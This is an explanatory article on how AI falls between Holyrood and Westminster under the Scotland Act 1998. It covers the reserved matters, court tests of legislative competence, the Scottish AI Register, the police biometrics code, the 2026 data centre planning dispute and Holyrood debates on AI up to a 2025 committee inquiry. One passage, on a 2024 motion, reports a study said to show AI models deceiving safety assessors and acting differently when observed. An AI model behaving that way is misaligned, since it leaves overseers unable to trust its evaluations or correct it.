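# AI and Scottish devolution: what Scotland can regulate, what Holyrood has debated, and relations with the UK Government

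## Which powers over AI does Scotland have, and which are kept by Westminster?

The UK Parliament at Westminster can legislate for Scotland on any subject. Under devolution, the Scottish Parliament, which first met in 1999, can legislate on many subjects but not all. Artificial intelligence (AI) falls partly within the Scottish Parliament's powers and partly outside them. For example, a school, a police force and a bank may all use the same language model, but the Scottish Parliament makes most of the law on schools and policing, while Westminster makes the law on banking.

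The Scottish Parliament, usually called Holyrood after its site in Edinburgh, has 129 members (MSPs). The Scottish National Party (SNP) won 58 seats at the election of 7 May 2026, seven short of a majority, according to the Institute for Government. The Scottish Government, led by First Minister John Swinney of the SNP, runs devolved services such as hospitals and schools. MSPs re-elected Swinney after three rounds of voting, the Morning Star reported in *Swinney re-elected First Minister* (2026).

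### The reserved powers model

Schedule 5 to the Scotland Act 1998 lists the reserved matters, on which only the UK Parliament may change the law. Any subject not on the list is devolved, so Holyrood can legislate on it. *The courts, devolution and constitutional review* (McCorkindale, 2017) describes the result as a plenary power to make laws, subject to specific limits.

The list of reserved matters has no entry for AI and no general entry for technology or software, so lawyers have to work out whether each use of AI is reserved from its subject. The broad headings can mislead because the reservations cover elements within a policy area and not the whole of it, as McKay points out in *How devolution works*, a 2026 briefing from the Scottish Parliament's research service, SPICe.

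Some entries use general words, such as "intellectual property". Others refer to the "subject-matter" of a named Act, and Part III of the Schedule fixes that subject-matter as it stood on 1 July 1999. The data protection entry still refers to the Data Protection Act 1998 and a European directive of 1995, although both have since been replaced. This matters less for AI than it might, because the 1998 Act already gave people rights over automated decisions.

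The table sets out the main reservations for AI, with examples of what a law on each subject would reach.

| Place in Schedule 5 | What Westminster keeps | Examples involving AI | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Data protection | Training or running a model on personal data | None |
| C10 | Telecommunications, internet services, encryption | Online platforms and messaging | Police authorisations to interfere with property |
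| C7 | Sale of goods and services to consumers; safety of consumer services | Paid chatbots and health apps | Publicly provided consumer advice; food safety |
| C8 | Product standards, safety, labelling and liability | Robots, toys, medical devices | Food, seeds, pesticides; consumer advice |
| C4 | Intellectual property | Copyright in training data | Plant varieties |
| H1, H2 | Employment rights; health and safety at work | Hiring software, automated management | Agricultural wages |
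| L2 | Equal opportunities | Discrimination by an algorithm | Encouragement; extra duties on Scottish public bodies |
| A3 | Financial services | Credit scoring, insurance pricing | Bank holidays |
| J4 | Medicines; prices of medical supplies to the health service | Pricing of hospital equipment | Some animal feed and veterinary matters |
| D1 | Electricity generation, transmission and supply | Power for data centres | Pollution control; consumer advice |
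| B8 | National security, interception of communications | Intelligence analysis | Some police surveillance |
| Part I, paragraph 7 | Foreign affairs and trade regulation | AI treaties | Implementing international obligations |

Medical devices have no entry of their own, and the medicines section, J4, does not mention them. Westminster controls their approval through C8, which covers product safety and the technical standards the UK inherited from the EU. A recent amendment, paragraph 4A of Part III, supports this reading. It allowed Holyrood to give ministers a power to identify substances or devices for assisted dying, provided the bill was passed by 7 May 2026. MSPs would have had little need for this exception if they could already legislate freely on devices.

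The scope of the entry for internet services is less clear, because the Schedule does not define the term. Most people use AI models over the internet, so a very broad reading would prevent Holyrood from making nearly any rule about AI. Courts are unlikely to read the entry that broadly, because they consider the purpose of a disputed law.

L2 reserves equal opportunities to Westminster, with exceptions that give Scotland some room to legislate. Holyrood cannot modify the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination across Great Britain, but it can supplement the Act where Scottish public bodies carry out devolved functions. It can also require those bodies to take action that the Act does not prohibit. These exceptions seem to cover a duty on councils to test software for racial bias before using it to allocate housing, though they would not cover a similar duty on private landlords.

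Holyrood also has more power over policing than the national security entry implies. B8 reserves the interception of communications, but not surveillance that doesn't interfere with property. Facial recognition cameras in a public street are closer to that kind of surveillance than to a phone tap. Holyrood can therefore legislate on police use of facial recognition, although the images remain personal data under UK law.

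### What is left to Holyrood

Health services, education, policing, land-use planning and purchasing by Scottish public bodies are devolved. Most private law is also devolved, including contract, property and delict (the Scots term for civil wrongs such as negligence). MSPs can make rules on AI in classrooms and on evidence from software in Scottish criminal trials, and planning law gives Scottish authorities a say over where data centres are built.

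Section B13 also leaves Holyrood in control of public access to information held by most Scottish public bodies, so it could compel them to publish details of the algorithms they use. Part III leaves Scottish ministers free to give financial assistance to businesses, including AI companies, though Westminster regulates subsidies that distort competition.

Commentators differ on how much power this gives Scotland. Steel, in *Governing AI in the legislative gap*, argues that the Scottish Government delivers health and education without any power to regulate the underlying technology, and that Scotland cannot legislate on AI safety. The first claim is largely right for technology sold as a product, but the second is too broad. A rule that a clinician must check an AI system's advice before a hospital discharges a patient is a safety rule, and it concerns the running of the health service, which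 is devolved. Gibson, Macfie and Tariq (2026), in *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31*, say more accurately that Scotland has no comprehensive AI law and can regulate AI in devolved areas, while significant parts of the field stay with Westminster.

The Scottish Government appears to share that view. *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* (2026) commits it to reviewing by 2027 whether devolved areas need additional safeguards for particular sectors.

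### How courts decide whether a law is reserved

Few laws concern only one subject. A bill on AI in schools will involve personal data, commercial software and teachers' working conditions as well as education. Section 29 of the Scotland Act sets the limits within which Holyrood can make valid law, known as its legislative competence. A provision is outside those limits if it "relates to reserved matters". In *Martin v Most*, Lord Hope (2010) described section 29 as central to the devolution scheme.

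To apply the test, a court asks what the provision is for, taking into account its effect in all the circumstances. A provision does not "relate to" a reserved matter just because it touches on one. Lord Walker, also in *Martin v Most*, read the phrase as meaning "more than a loose or consequential connection".

In *The Christian Institute and others v The Lord Advocate* (2016), the UK Supreme Court applied the test to data, the subject on which AI laws are most likely to face it. The Children and Young People (Scotland) Act 2014 would have assigned every child a "named person", a professional responsible for promoting the child's wellbeing. To support this, the Act required health boards, councils and other bodies to share information about children. Four charities and three parents argued that these duties related to data protection and so were outside Holyrood's powers.

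The judges rejected that argument. They found that the data protection laws concern the standard of protection that personal data must receive and the means of securing it. The Scottish Act aimed to get information shared, but the court treated that aim as part of the Act's overall purpose of promoting children's wellbeing, and found that the Act did not detract from the data protection regime.

The charities and parents won on human rights grounds instead. Section 29 also bars Holyrood from legislating incompatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life. The court held unanimously that the information-sharing provisions were outside Holyrood's competence because they lacked the clarity and safeguards that Article 8 requires. Officials would have had to read the Scottish Act alongside the UK statute and the European directive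 to work out which rule prevailed, and confidential health information could have passed between public bodies without the child or the parents knowing.

On this reasoning, Holyrood could authorise health boards to pool patient records for a diagnostic model, provided the purpose was better care and the rules were clear about who could see what. A Scottish bill setting privacy standards for AI developers in general would probably fail at the first stage, because its purpose would be data protection.

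In the same judgment, the UK Supreme Court repeated a warning from *Imperial Tobacco v Lord Advocate* (2012) that if one of a provision's two purposes relates to a reserved matter, the provision is outside competence unless that purpose is of no real significance to what the provision seeks to achieve. In the tobacco case, the company argued that Scottish restrictions on the display and sale of tobacco were consumer protection and product safety law, but the court upheld them because their aim was public health, a devolved matter.

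### Human rights

Schedule 5 does not reserve human rights to Westminster, although people sometimes describe them as reserved. Its foreign affairs paragraph expressly leaves Holyrood free to observe and implement obligations under the European Convention. However, Schedule 4 bars Holyrood from modifying the Human Rights Act 1998, which people use to enforce their Convention rights in UK courts.

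MSPs cannot repeal or weaken the Human Rights Act, but they can add protections in devolved areas. For example, they could require that a person rather than a program decide whether a child should go into care.

A 2021 Supreme Court ruling limits how such protections can work. Holyrood had passed a bill to bring the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child into Scots law, and UK law officers referred it to the court. *Provisions of Scottish bills outside Holyrood's legislative competence*, in Scottish Legal News, quotes Lord Reed explaining that Scottish legislation cannot affect Westminster's unlimited power to make laws for Scotland. Holyrood may amend or repeal UK Acts in devolved areas, McKay explains, but may not make their meaning or effect depend on decisions by Scottish ministers or the courts. A Scottish charter of rights against automated decisions could therefore bind Scottish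 public bodies, but it could not let judges override UK Acts that permit such decisions.

### Westminster's reach into devolved areas

The UK Parliament can still legislate on any subject, including devolved ones. If a UK bill on AI covered hospitals or schools, the limit on Westminster would be political. Under the Sewel Convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's agreement, known as legislative consent. The Scottish Government lodges a memorandum explaining the bill, a committee examines it, and MSPs vote on whether to consent.

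The Scotland Act has recognised the convention since 2016, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that courts cannot enforce it. Before 2016 the convention applied more than 140 times, and Holyrood withheld consent once, over a welfare bill that the UK Government then amended. Since 2016 Westminster has passed several Acts after Holyrood refused consent. Relations have since improved, and McKay found no refusals between the change of UK Government in July 2024 and the Scottish election of May 2026.

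The convention covers bills but not the regulations that ministers make under them. This matters for technology because Acts in that area often leave the detail to ministers. Some recent Acts set their own requirements for such regulations. Under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, for example, UK ministers need the consent of Scottish ministers for certain regulations in devolved areas.

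Section 35 of the Scotland Act also lets a UK minister block a Scottish bill that is within Holyrood's competence. The minister can do this if the bill changes the law as it applies to reserved matters and there are reasonable grounds to believe the change would harm the operation of that law. Defence, national security and international obligations can also justify a block. UK ministers have used the power once, in 2023, against a bill on gender recognition. A Scottish AI bill with side effects on data protection or equality law could be blocked in this way.

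The United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020 can limit the effect of a Scottish rule after it has become law. Under the Act's principle of mutual recognition, goods that a business can lawfully sell in one part of the UK can be sold in the others without meeting different local requirements. A firm authorised to provide a service in one part needs no further authorisation in the others. A second principle, non-discrimination, prevents rules that put goods or service providers from other parts of the UK at a disadvantage.

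If Holyrood required companies to get a licence before offering AI tutoring, in order to maintain educational standards, a company already authorised in England to provide the same service could operate in Scotland without one. Its Scottish competitors would still need the licence. The Scottish law would remain valid but would not apply to the company authorised in England. Lawyers call this disapplying a law, as opposed to striking it down.

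Neither of the Act's principles currently applies to healthcare, social or transport services. UK ministers control the list of exclusions. They must ask devolved ministers for consent before changing it, but after one month they can go ahead even if those ministers have refused or not replied.

### A worked example: a hospital buys an AI triage tool

A Scottish health board, the public body that runs the hospitals in its region, might want software that ranks patients by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department.

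The purchase is devolved. The board buys under Scottish procurement rules, and Scottish ministers can tell it what to require of suppliers, such as evidence of accuracy among older patients or a right to inspect the system after an error. The board can negotiate the price or decline to buy. But if the software counts as a medical supply, J4 reserves any legal control of prices to Westminster.

Clinical use is devolved as well. Ministers and the board can decide whether a nurse must confirm every ranking and when staff should switch the tool off. The Scottish Government has promised a framework by 2027 for safe and ethical use of AI across health and social care. But section G2 reserves the professional regulation of doctors and nurses, so a doctor who relied carelessly on the software could face a UK regulator.

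Before any of this, the manufacturer has to meet UK medical device law if the software has a medical purpose, as triage software does. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, a UK body, oversees that law. Holyrood cannot set up a rival approval scheme for devices, but Scottish ministers can tell hospitals not to use an approved device.

UK data protection law applies to patient data regardless of the contract with the supplier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people rights to information and human review when an automated system takes a significant decision about them. Gibson and colleagues see a weakness in this protection because the Act does not specify how much human intervention is enough, and a reviewer might simply accept the software's recommendation. Holyrood could not change the data protection right, but it could set staffing and checking rules for emergency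 departments to make the review meaningful.

If the tool consistently ranked patients of one ethnic group too low, the Equality Act would apply, and Westminster controls its terms. The Act also requires public bodies to consider equality in their work. Gibson and colleagues cite a case against South Wales Police to show that people can challenge a public body in court for failing to assess an algorithm's risks properly. Under the exceptions in L2, Holyrood could go further and require health boards to run regular bias tests.

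Holyrood and Westminster each control part of the law on compensation for harm. Suppose the software marks a patient with chest pain as a minor case, staff accept the ranking, and the patient has a heart attack in the waiting room. A claim that the board failed to take reasonable care rests on the Scots law of negligence, which Holyrood can change. A claim that the manufacturer supplied a defective product rests on product liability law, which C8 reserves to Westminster. Under section 29 of the Scotland Act, a Holyrood reform of private law that affects reserved subjects can be valid if its purpose is to make the law apply consistently to reserved and devolved matters. Holyrood could therefore reform negligence law generally, including for AI companies, but a new scheme of liability for defective AI products would need an Act of the UK Parliament.

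## How has Scotland used its own powers over AI?

Scotland has made most of its AI rules without new legislation. Ministers have relied on instructions to public bodies, guidance, and directions under existing planning law. Policing is the main exception, because a 2020 Act set up an independent commissioner for biometric data.

### The Scottish AI Register

The Scottish AI Register is a public database of AI systems that Scottish public bodies use or are developing. It has a general description of each system and more detail on how the system processes data. The public can leave feedback.

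The Register opened in March 2023 as a voluntary scheme, according to Morton Fraser MacRoberts' *Scotland's mandatory public sector AI register* (2024). A year later ministers announced that registration would become compulsory across the public sector in phases, starting with the government's own departments. The Scottish Government's announcement, *Increasing AI transparency*, described Scotland as the first part of the UK to do this. The UK-wide equivalent, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, became mandatory in January 2025.

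The duty to register comes from ministers, not statute. In a freedom of information response of December 2025, *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), the Scottish Government wrote that ministers had "mandated use of the Register". Public bodies must record AI still under development and any AI use that is not "centrally delivered". The exception presumably means that bodies need not each register a tool they all share.

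This kind of instruction works well inside government departments, which answer to ministers. It carries less weight with councils, which have their own elected members and legal powers. Holyrood could give the Register a basis in law, but has not.

In December 2025, 21 months after the announcement, officials were still working to extend the Register across Scotland. But in its 2026 *New AI strategy for Scotland update*, the government told a Holyrood committee that use of the Register "remains mandated for the public sector". The mandate therefore seems to cover more of the public sector than the Register does in practice.

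Outsiders cannot easily tell how complete the Register is, because the government keeps no other central list of AI systems. The person who made the information request had also asked for the names of AI suppliers and the cost of their contracts. Officials refused because searching all the government's records would have cost more than the £600 limit for such requests. They were still designing a tool to record AI risks centrally, which individual teams were recording locally.

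### Health, social care and policing

The health and social care framework promised for 2027 is still only a commitment. The Scottish Government describes it in the 2026 AI strategy as "rigorous" and "trusted", but does not say whether it will be binding. Ministers can instruct health boards, so they could make it compulsory in hospitals without a new Act. Social care would be harder, because private firms and charities provide much of it under contract to councils. A rule on software that predicts falls in care homes, for example, would have to go into those contracts or into the standards that inspectors apply.

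The rules for the police have a firmer legal basis. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 created an independent commissioner and required a code of practice on how the police collect, use, keep and destroy biometric data, such as fingerprints, DNA and images of faces. The code took effect in November 2022. Police Scotland, the Scottish Police Authority and the body that investigates complaints against the police must comply with it. If one does not, the commissioner can issue a compliance notice and take the matter to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court.

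The code's principles require the police to have a legal basis for using biometric data and to show that the use is necessary and proportionate, but the code does not ban facial recognition. Live facial recognition would be hard to justify under this test, because cameras in a shopping street scan everyone who walks past to find a few people on a watchlist. Comparing one image of a suspect with photographs the police already hold is easier to justify.

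The code does not apply to private companies. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces has to follow UK data protection law instead.

### The data centre dispute

Planning is devolved, which gives Scotland a say over the very large data centres that AI companies need. SPICe Spotlight's *Data centres* (2026) reports that a hyperscale data centre is usually understood to have at least 5,000 servers, though there is no formal definition. The Scottish ministers' 2026 measures apply to any data centre with a power capacity above 50 megawatts (MW).

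Some proposals are far larger than that. The developer of the Cato site at Auchtertool in Fife expects it to use up to 4,000 gigawatt hours of electricity a year. SPICe calculates that this equals 7.7% of the electricity Scotland generated in 2024, or what 1.6 million typical households use in a year. In *Greens call for halt to spread of hyperscale data centres*, the Scottish Greens put the combined demand of 24 announced schemes at 6,000 MW, more than one and a half times Scotland's peak demand. Developers may never build some of these schemes, but even a few would significantly increase demand on the grid.

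Water has been a smaller problem so far. Scottish Water, the public water company, says the 13 sites now operating take about 0.006% of its daily supply.

National planning policy favoured the developers. The Scottish Government had made "green data centres" part of a national development, a status that lets objectors dispute a project's details but not the need for it. But the government had not defined "green", so each council had to decide which proposals qualified.

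In December 2025 the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland and the Environmental Rights Centre for Scotland asked ministers to pause planning decisions. They wanted an analysis of the effects on the grid and climate targets, national planning guidance, and an environmental assessment of every hyperscale proposal.

Edinburgh councillors voted in March 2026 to explore a temporary ban on data centre developments. One of their concerns was the lack of a definition of "green", according to Data Centre Review's *SNP backs calls for temporary ban on AI data centre developments*. Council officials then warned that Edinburgh could not ban applications outright, because a planning authority has to consider each one it receives, and that developers would probably challenge a policy of blanket refusal in court. In June the council rejected a data centre at a former Royal Bank of Scotland building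 and called on the Scottish Government to impose a moratorium, according to Holyrood magazine's *Scotland could block hyperscale data centres*.

The First Minister did not agree to one. When Ross Greer, a Green MSP, asked on 18 June what a green data centre was, Swinney defined it as one "approved with due account taken of the environmental implications". That is little help to a council, which needs a definition before it decides whether to approve a data centre. The Greens also asked for a pause until there was a national plan, and Swinney replied that Parliament should have a wider debate about where such decisions are made. A week later, he told MSPs that his government was considering national guidance.

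Swinney's party, the SNP, went further in July. Its National Council, which makes party policy, voted for a temporary moratorium on all data centre applications not yet approved. It sent the motion to the Scottish Government for consideration, according to IET's *Scotland mulls AI data centre ban as energy concerns grow*. One critic quoted in Holyrood magazine said a moratorium would undermine economic growth and put off investors. The industry group techUK has estimated that data centres could add £44 billion to the UK economy by 2035.

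In August, the planning minister, Hannah Mary Goodlad, responded with a direction requiring councils to notify ministers of any data centre application above 50 MW within seven days of validating it. The Scottish Government's *Data centre planning direction* (2026) also announced that ministers would themselves decide an appeal over a proposed data centre in Edinburgh, after a planning official had examined the appeal and made a recommendation.

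### The new environmental assessments

On the same day in August, Goodlad ordered environmental impact assessments for two proposals, one in Fife and one in Edinburgh. Developers must use these assessments to set out a project's likely effects, including those on wildlife, water, human health and the climate. Some developments, including nuclear power stations and steelworks, always need one. Data centres were not among them, so councils judged them case by case. The planning authority had decided that the 200 MW Edinburgh proposal did not need an assessment.

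On 16 September, a few hours before MSPs debated the subject, Goodlad made assessments compulsory for all new data centres above 50 MW. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) states that smaller ones will still go through the case-by-case test. The new rule gives councils and the public more information but does not oblige a council to refuse a scheme with a poor assessment.

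It is less clear whether the rule covers applications that developers had already submitted. *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains* (Arthur, 2026) says that it applies to new and existing applications. Goodlad said the same in the debate, according to *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (Stop Climate Chaos Scotland, 2026), a letter to the minister from a coalition of more than 70 organisations. But the coalition noted that the direction mentions only new applications, and asked Goodlad to confirm in writing that it also covers existing ones. A developer who wanted to avoid an assessment could rely on the text of the direction, though ministers can still order an assessment for an individual site, as they did in August.

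### The vote of 16 September 2026

The Scottish Greens brought the debate. Their motion called for a moratorium on planning applications for new hyperscale data centres until the government produced a new strategy and updated planning guidance, taking account of the cumulative effects on energy demand and the environment.

Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Making sense of the Scottish Parliament vote on data centres* (2026) explains that every other party proposed changes to the wording of the Greens' motion, but only Labour's amendment included a delay to planning decisions. The final text dropped the word "moratorium" and combined proposals from several parties. The SNP, Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted for it, the Conservatives and Reform UK voted against, and the Greens abstained.

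*Parliament votes to pause data centre applications until guidance is in place* (Jones, 2026) reproduces the agreed wording, which calls for national planning guidance and a clear definition of a hyperscale data centre, and states that decisions must rest on "community consent". The wording also proposes that communities near the sites should benefit financially, possibly through changes to business rates, a devolved tax. Beyond planning, it calls for strong domestic regulation of AI and international collaboration on AI safety.

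The passage on timing says there should be "no decisions on planning or consenting" for these applications until the guidance is complete, but the text gives two different deadlines for that guidance. It welcomes the government's commitment to produce guidance by the end of 2026, then asks ministers only to report back by that date and to publish in full within 12 months. If ministers took the full 12 months, the delay could last until September 2027. Goodlad told MSPs that the guidance would appear by the end of 2026.

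### Did campaigners win a pause?

Jones (2026), the director of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, argues in *Celebrating a big win and planning what comes next* that the Labour wording had the same effect as the moratorium in the Green motion, and rejects press reports that nothing had changed.

This view is reasonable politically. The governing party voted for a text that opposes any decisions before the guidance is ready, so it would be embarrassing for ministers to approve a large data centre before then.

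There was no legal pause. A motion of this kind records the Scottish Parliament's opinion but does not change planning law or bind councils. Councils must still deal with the applications before them, and a developer who waits too long for a decision can appeal to ministers.

Ministers could have made the pause binding. Planning law allows them to issue a direction restricting the granting of permission, and to "call in" an application and decide it themselves. SPICe describes another method, which the government already uses for coal mines and fracking. Ministers announce that they do not support such developments, and a council that intends to approve one must tell them first, so that they can call it in and refuse it. The August direction on data centres is weaker because it requires councils to notify ministers when an application arrives, but not when they are about to approve it.

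The day after the vote, MSPs asked whether councils could still approve data centres before the end of the year. According to Friends of the Earth Scotland, the government repeatedly said this was "unlikely" but would not use its powers to rule it out.

Campaigners recognised that the motion had not stopped applications. On the day of the vote, Jones called on ministers to take over those that were close to a decision. Two weeks later, Stop Climate Chaos Scotland wrote that the pause appeared to depend on a voluntary agreement between the developer and the council. It pointed to a hyperscale application at Larbert, near Falkirk, that was due for a decision on 4 October, well before the guidance. A petition from Jones's charity for a formal moratorium, *Moratorium on planning applications for all hyperscale data centres* (Scottish Parliament, 2026), is still open. On 8 October the petitions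 committee agreed to ask the government for more information.

The guidance had not appeared by 2 December 2026, when Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee sets out concerns over data centres* reported that the Climate Action Committee had sent ministers its initial findings to consider before publishing the guidance. Witnesses had told the committee that the company applying for planning permission might not be the one that runs the site. That could make it hard for a council to know what a data centre is for, or to hold anyone to promises about jobs and waste heat.

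Even complete guidance will not settle grid connections, which are reserved to Westminster. A council can refuse a data centre planning permission, but it cannot give an approved one a place in the queue for a grid connection. The National Energy System Operator, which plans the grid across Great Britain, does not expect to finish its plan for where energy infrastructure should go until the end of 2027. If the Scottish guidance arrives on time, ministers will have written it without knowing what that plan contains.

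The Scottish Government is writing the rules for the data centre industry, but it also wants some of these projects to succeed. Its AI strategy commits it to promoting data centre investment, including the AI Growth Zone in Lanarkshire, and to exploring "Green AI-Ready" zones that councils could designate in their local plans.

### The review of devolved safeguards

The Scottish Government promised in its AI strategy to complete a review of safeguards by 2027, which could lead to firmer rules in other areas. It has also promised a report on the scope and need for AI regulation in Scotland. Neither promise commits ministers to legislate.

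The strategy suggests testing changes to regulation in "sandboxes", controlled settings in which a regulator can try out a rule before applying it widely. For example, a health board could run a scheduling tool in one clinic under draft rules on human checks, and ministers could see whether the checks caught any errors before requiring them in every hospital.

The government also wants the review to show closer alignment with the EU AI Act, which does not apply in Scotland. The UK Withdrawal from the European Union (Continuity) (Scotland) Act 2021 could help, because it lets ministers make regulations that keep devolved law in line with new EU law, without a new Act for each change. This power began in March 2021 for an initial six years, which ministers can extend to ten, and it is still in force. Ministers first used it in 2022, to adopt newer EU standards for drinking water.

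Scottish ministers could use the power to bring only a small part of the EU AI Act into Scots law, because much of that Act regulates AI systems as products, and product safety is reserved. But the EU Act also requires public bodies to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them, and ministers could probably copy that duty for councils and health boards. The strategy proposes no regulations of this kind, and its chapter on regulation does not mention the 2021 Act.

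## What have MSPs debated and investigated?

MSPs held general debates on AI in 2018, 2019, 2023 and 2024, and only the 2019 debate ended in a vote. The 2018 and 2024 debates were members' business debates, which are short, led by a backbench MSP and not voted on. The government held the 2023 debate without a motion.

### Jobs and existential threat, 2018

In early 2018 Bill Bowman, a Conservative MSP, asked ministers how they would ensure that automation and AI increased employment opportunities. Kenneth Gibson, an SNP backbencher, quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking during the exchange (Kirkaldy, 2018, *The robots are coming*). The minister, Jamie Hepburn, called such views "somewhat alarmist".

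Gibson led a debate on the subject on 18 April. The motion, given in full in the Scottish Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence, Future Prosperity, a Threat to Employment or Existential Threat?* (2018), cited an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that AI could add up to £16.7 billion a year to Scotland's economy by 2030. It also cited another report's warning that Scottish cities could lose 230,000 jobs to automation and globalisation by then.

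The motion then discussed the existential threat in its title. It cited the view of Kevin Warwick, a professor at Coventry University, that people could not simply switch off networked AI systems that "go rogue". It also cited Elon Musk's view that AI threatened humanity as much as climate change or nuclear war. The motion predicted a "singularity", an extremely intelligent machine able to improve itself, within three or four decades.

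The debate seems to have been mostly about the economy. In *Parliamentary Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, Scarff lists the debate's key points as jobs, skills, transparency and ethical governance, and says many of the speeches were similar. MSPs also encouraged the government to develop an AI strategy, which it published in 2021.

### The 2019 vote

The government brought its own motion on 13 November 2019. Kate Forbes, then the minister for the digital economy, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Driven Technologies* (2019) that AI and data could improve life in Scotland if the country had a strong ethical framework and a national system for sharing data.

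The Greens objected that these conditions did not yet exist. Harvie (2019) proposed an amendment stating that an ethical framework needed "robust enforcement mechanisms, which are currently absent". The amendment also raised concerns about issues including social bias in automated systems, the safety of automated weapons and the difficulty of whistleblowing when no human is involved in a decision. MSPs rejected the amendment by 69 votes to 24. Harvie's concern about enforcement was reasonable, since neither the biometrics commissioner nor the AI Register existed yet.

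Labour and the Conservatives were more interested in industrial policy. Grant (2019), for Labour, proposed an amendment calling for AI to be part of a wider Scottish industrial strategy that would stop AI from widening gender and economic inequalities. It passed by 66 votes to 22, with five abstentions. Lockhart (2019), for the Conservatives, proposed one urging the Scottish Government to work with the UK Government under the AI Sector Deal, a UK programme to support AI research and skills. The Parliament's website lists the Conservative amendment as not voted on, but the final motion includes its text, so MSPs probably accepted it without a count.

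### The government's debate of June 2023

MSPs next held a general debate on AI on 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT became available. Carter noted in *Scotland's Innovation Minister Concerned Over UK AI Regulation Plans* that prominent technology figures had signed a statement that week calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Richard Lochhead, then innovation minister, opened the debate. In *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive artificial intelligence* (Lochhead, 2023), he told MSPs that regulatory action was needed but that the UK Government held most of the relevant powers. He said that data protection, consumer protection, equality and human rights, employment, medical devices, telecommunications, financial services and self-driving cars were all reserved.

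The list is mostly right, but it understates Holyrood's powers over human rights and equality. Lochhead mentioned the AI Register and several health projects, including one to detect skin cancer in under 25 minutes, but proposed no Scottish legislation.

Lochhead complained mainly about the UK Government's plan, published that March, to have existing regulators apply general principles to AI without a new law. He was "a bit concerned" that this "hands-off, non-statutory" approach would "not meet Scotland's needs", and contrasted it with other countries' responses. He added in the chamber that UK ministers might be softening their position, according to FutureScot's *Scotland's innovation minister calls for four nation summit on AI*.

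Lochhead took the warnings about advanced AI less seriously. He told MSPs that most experts did not expect AI to surpass human intelligence without several new breakthroughs, and that talk of an impending singularity involved "a large dose of fiction". He thought long-term and hypothetical risks should not distract governments from bias, job losses and election manipulation. He also mentioned a suspicion that some technology companies were asking for regulation to keep out competitors.

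The Conservative reply was mainly about the Scottish Government's record. Jamie Halcro Johnston shared the ambition to develop the AI sector, but argued that the sector needed better training, infrastructure and broadband. He complained that ministers had repeatedly broken their promises on broadband, and said the renewables "powerhouse" they once promised had not produced the expected number of jobs. FutureScot does not quote him defending the UK Government's approach to regulation, although his party was in power at Westminster.

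Willie Rennie, a Liberal Democrat, was more worried about the technology itself. He warned that AI could develop fast enough to overwhelm democratic systems unless governments cooperated globally. He supported an ethical charter for AI, similar to the Hippocratic oath, but thought it would work only if countries acted together. He also feared that AI would concentrate wealth and cause unemployment, and wanted politicians to consider how to guarantee people a basic income.

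MSPs had no decision to take at the end of the debate, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023). During the debate, Lochhead called for a four nations summit and commissioned an independent review of Scotland's AI strategy from the Scottish AI Alliance, a partnership between the government and the Data Lab, an innovation centre. The Alliance worked on the review until 2024, and the new strategy appeared in March 2026, nearly three years after the debate.

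### Deepfakes, deception and catastrophic risk

AI safety campaigners were next mentioned in a motion by Kevin Stewart, an SNP backbencher. Stewart (2024), in *ControlAI Campaign*, asked the Parliament to support the goals of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. But the motion was about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. It called on the UK Government to consider making it a crime to create or share them and holding the developers of AI models liable for negligence. Eighteen other MSPs signed it, including Labour and Green members. The Parliament's website lists it as "fallen" and shows no vote, so it appears to have lapsed.

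Emma Roddick of the SNP raised the wider dangers of AI in the chamber on 29 October 2024. Her motion, *Recognising the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Roddick, 2024), cited the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on job losses and military AI's threat to humanity. Unlike Gibson's 2018 motion, which relied on predictions, it also pointed to the reported behaviour of existing systems. It described a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study as showing that AI models had begun to deceive safety assessors and to behave differently under observation.

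Twenty other MSPs signed Roddick's motion, but fewer than 15 members attended the debate, according to *MSPs call for AI regulation 'before it's too late'* (Villegas, 2024). The timing may have reduced attendance, because members' business normally comes after the day's votes. The Scottish Parliament (2024) recorded that this meeting closed at 6.36 pm.

Roddick argued that legislators had to tell developers "where they cannot take their technology". She also wanted workers to have a say in which decisions their employers hand over to AI, and questioned whether the industry's growth was worth its energy use.

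Brian Whittle, a Conservative, agreed with much of this but warned that "doomsday scenarios" could make Scotland miss the benefits, such as better cancer care and more free time for frontline health staff. Michael Marra, the only Labour MSP to take part, was most concerned about hostile states using AI to interfere in elections. Lochhead closed the debate by repeating that most regulation was up to the UK Government. He was more hopeful than in 2023, because the new Labour government in London had promised an AI bill.

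In 2025, Patrick Harvie told Lochhead that AI could bring great benefits but also "catastrophic risks". He asked whether the Scottish Government had carried out a risk assessment, when it would publish the results and what they implied for regulation. Harvie pointed out that the 2021 strategy contained little about risk, even though it endorsed the OECD principle that potential risks should be "continually assessed and managed". Scarff had earlier asked how this principle would work in practice.

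Lochhead replied that regulation should balance risks and benefits and that Scotland should guard against diverging from EU rules. He promised to take Harvie's points into account in the new AI strategy. In FutureScot's report of the answer, he did not say whether a risk assessment existed.

In the same session Liz Smith, a Conservative, asked about misinformation and elections. Lochhead complained that the UK had concentrated on long-term threats from frontier AI and given too little attention to immediate problems such as deepfakes. He had held a similar view in 2023.

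### The economy committee's inquiry

MSPs can question outside experts in committees but not in chamber debates. The education committee heard from four witnesses on AI in December 2023, including a physics teacher who led AI integration at Dunblane High School, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Minutes* (2023). The Economy and Fair Work Committee held a longer inquiry, with three sessions in November 2025, to influence the government's new AI strategy.

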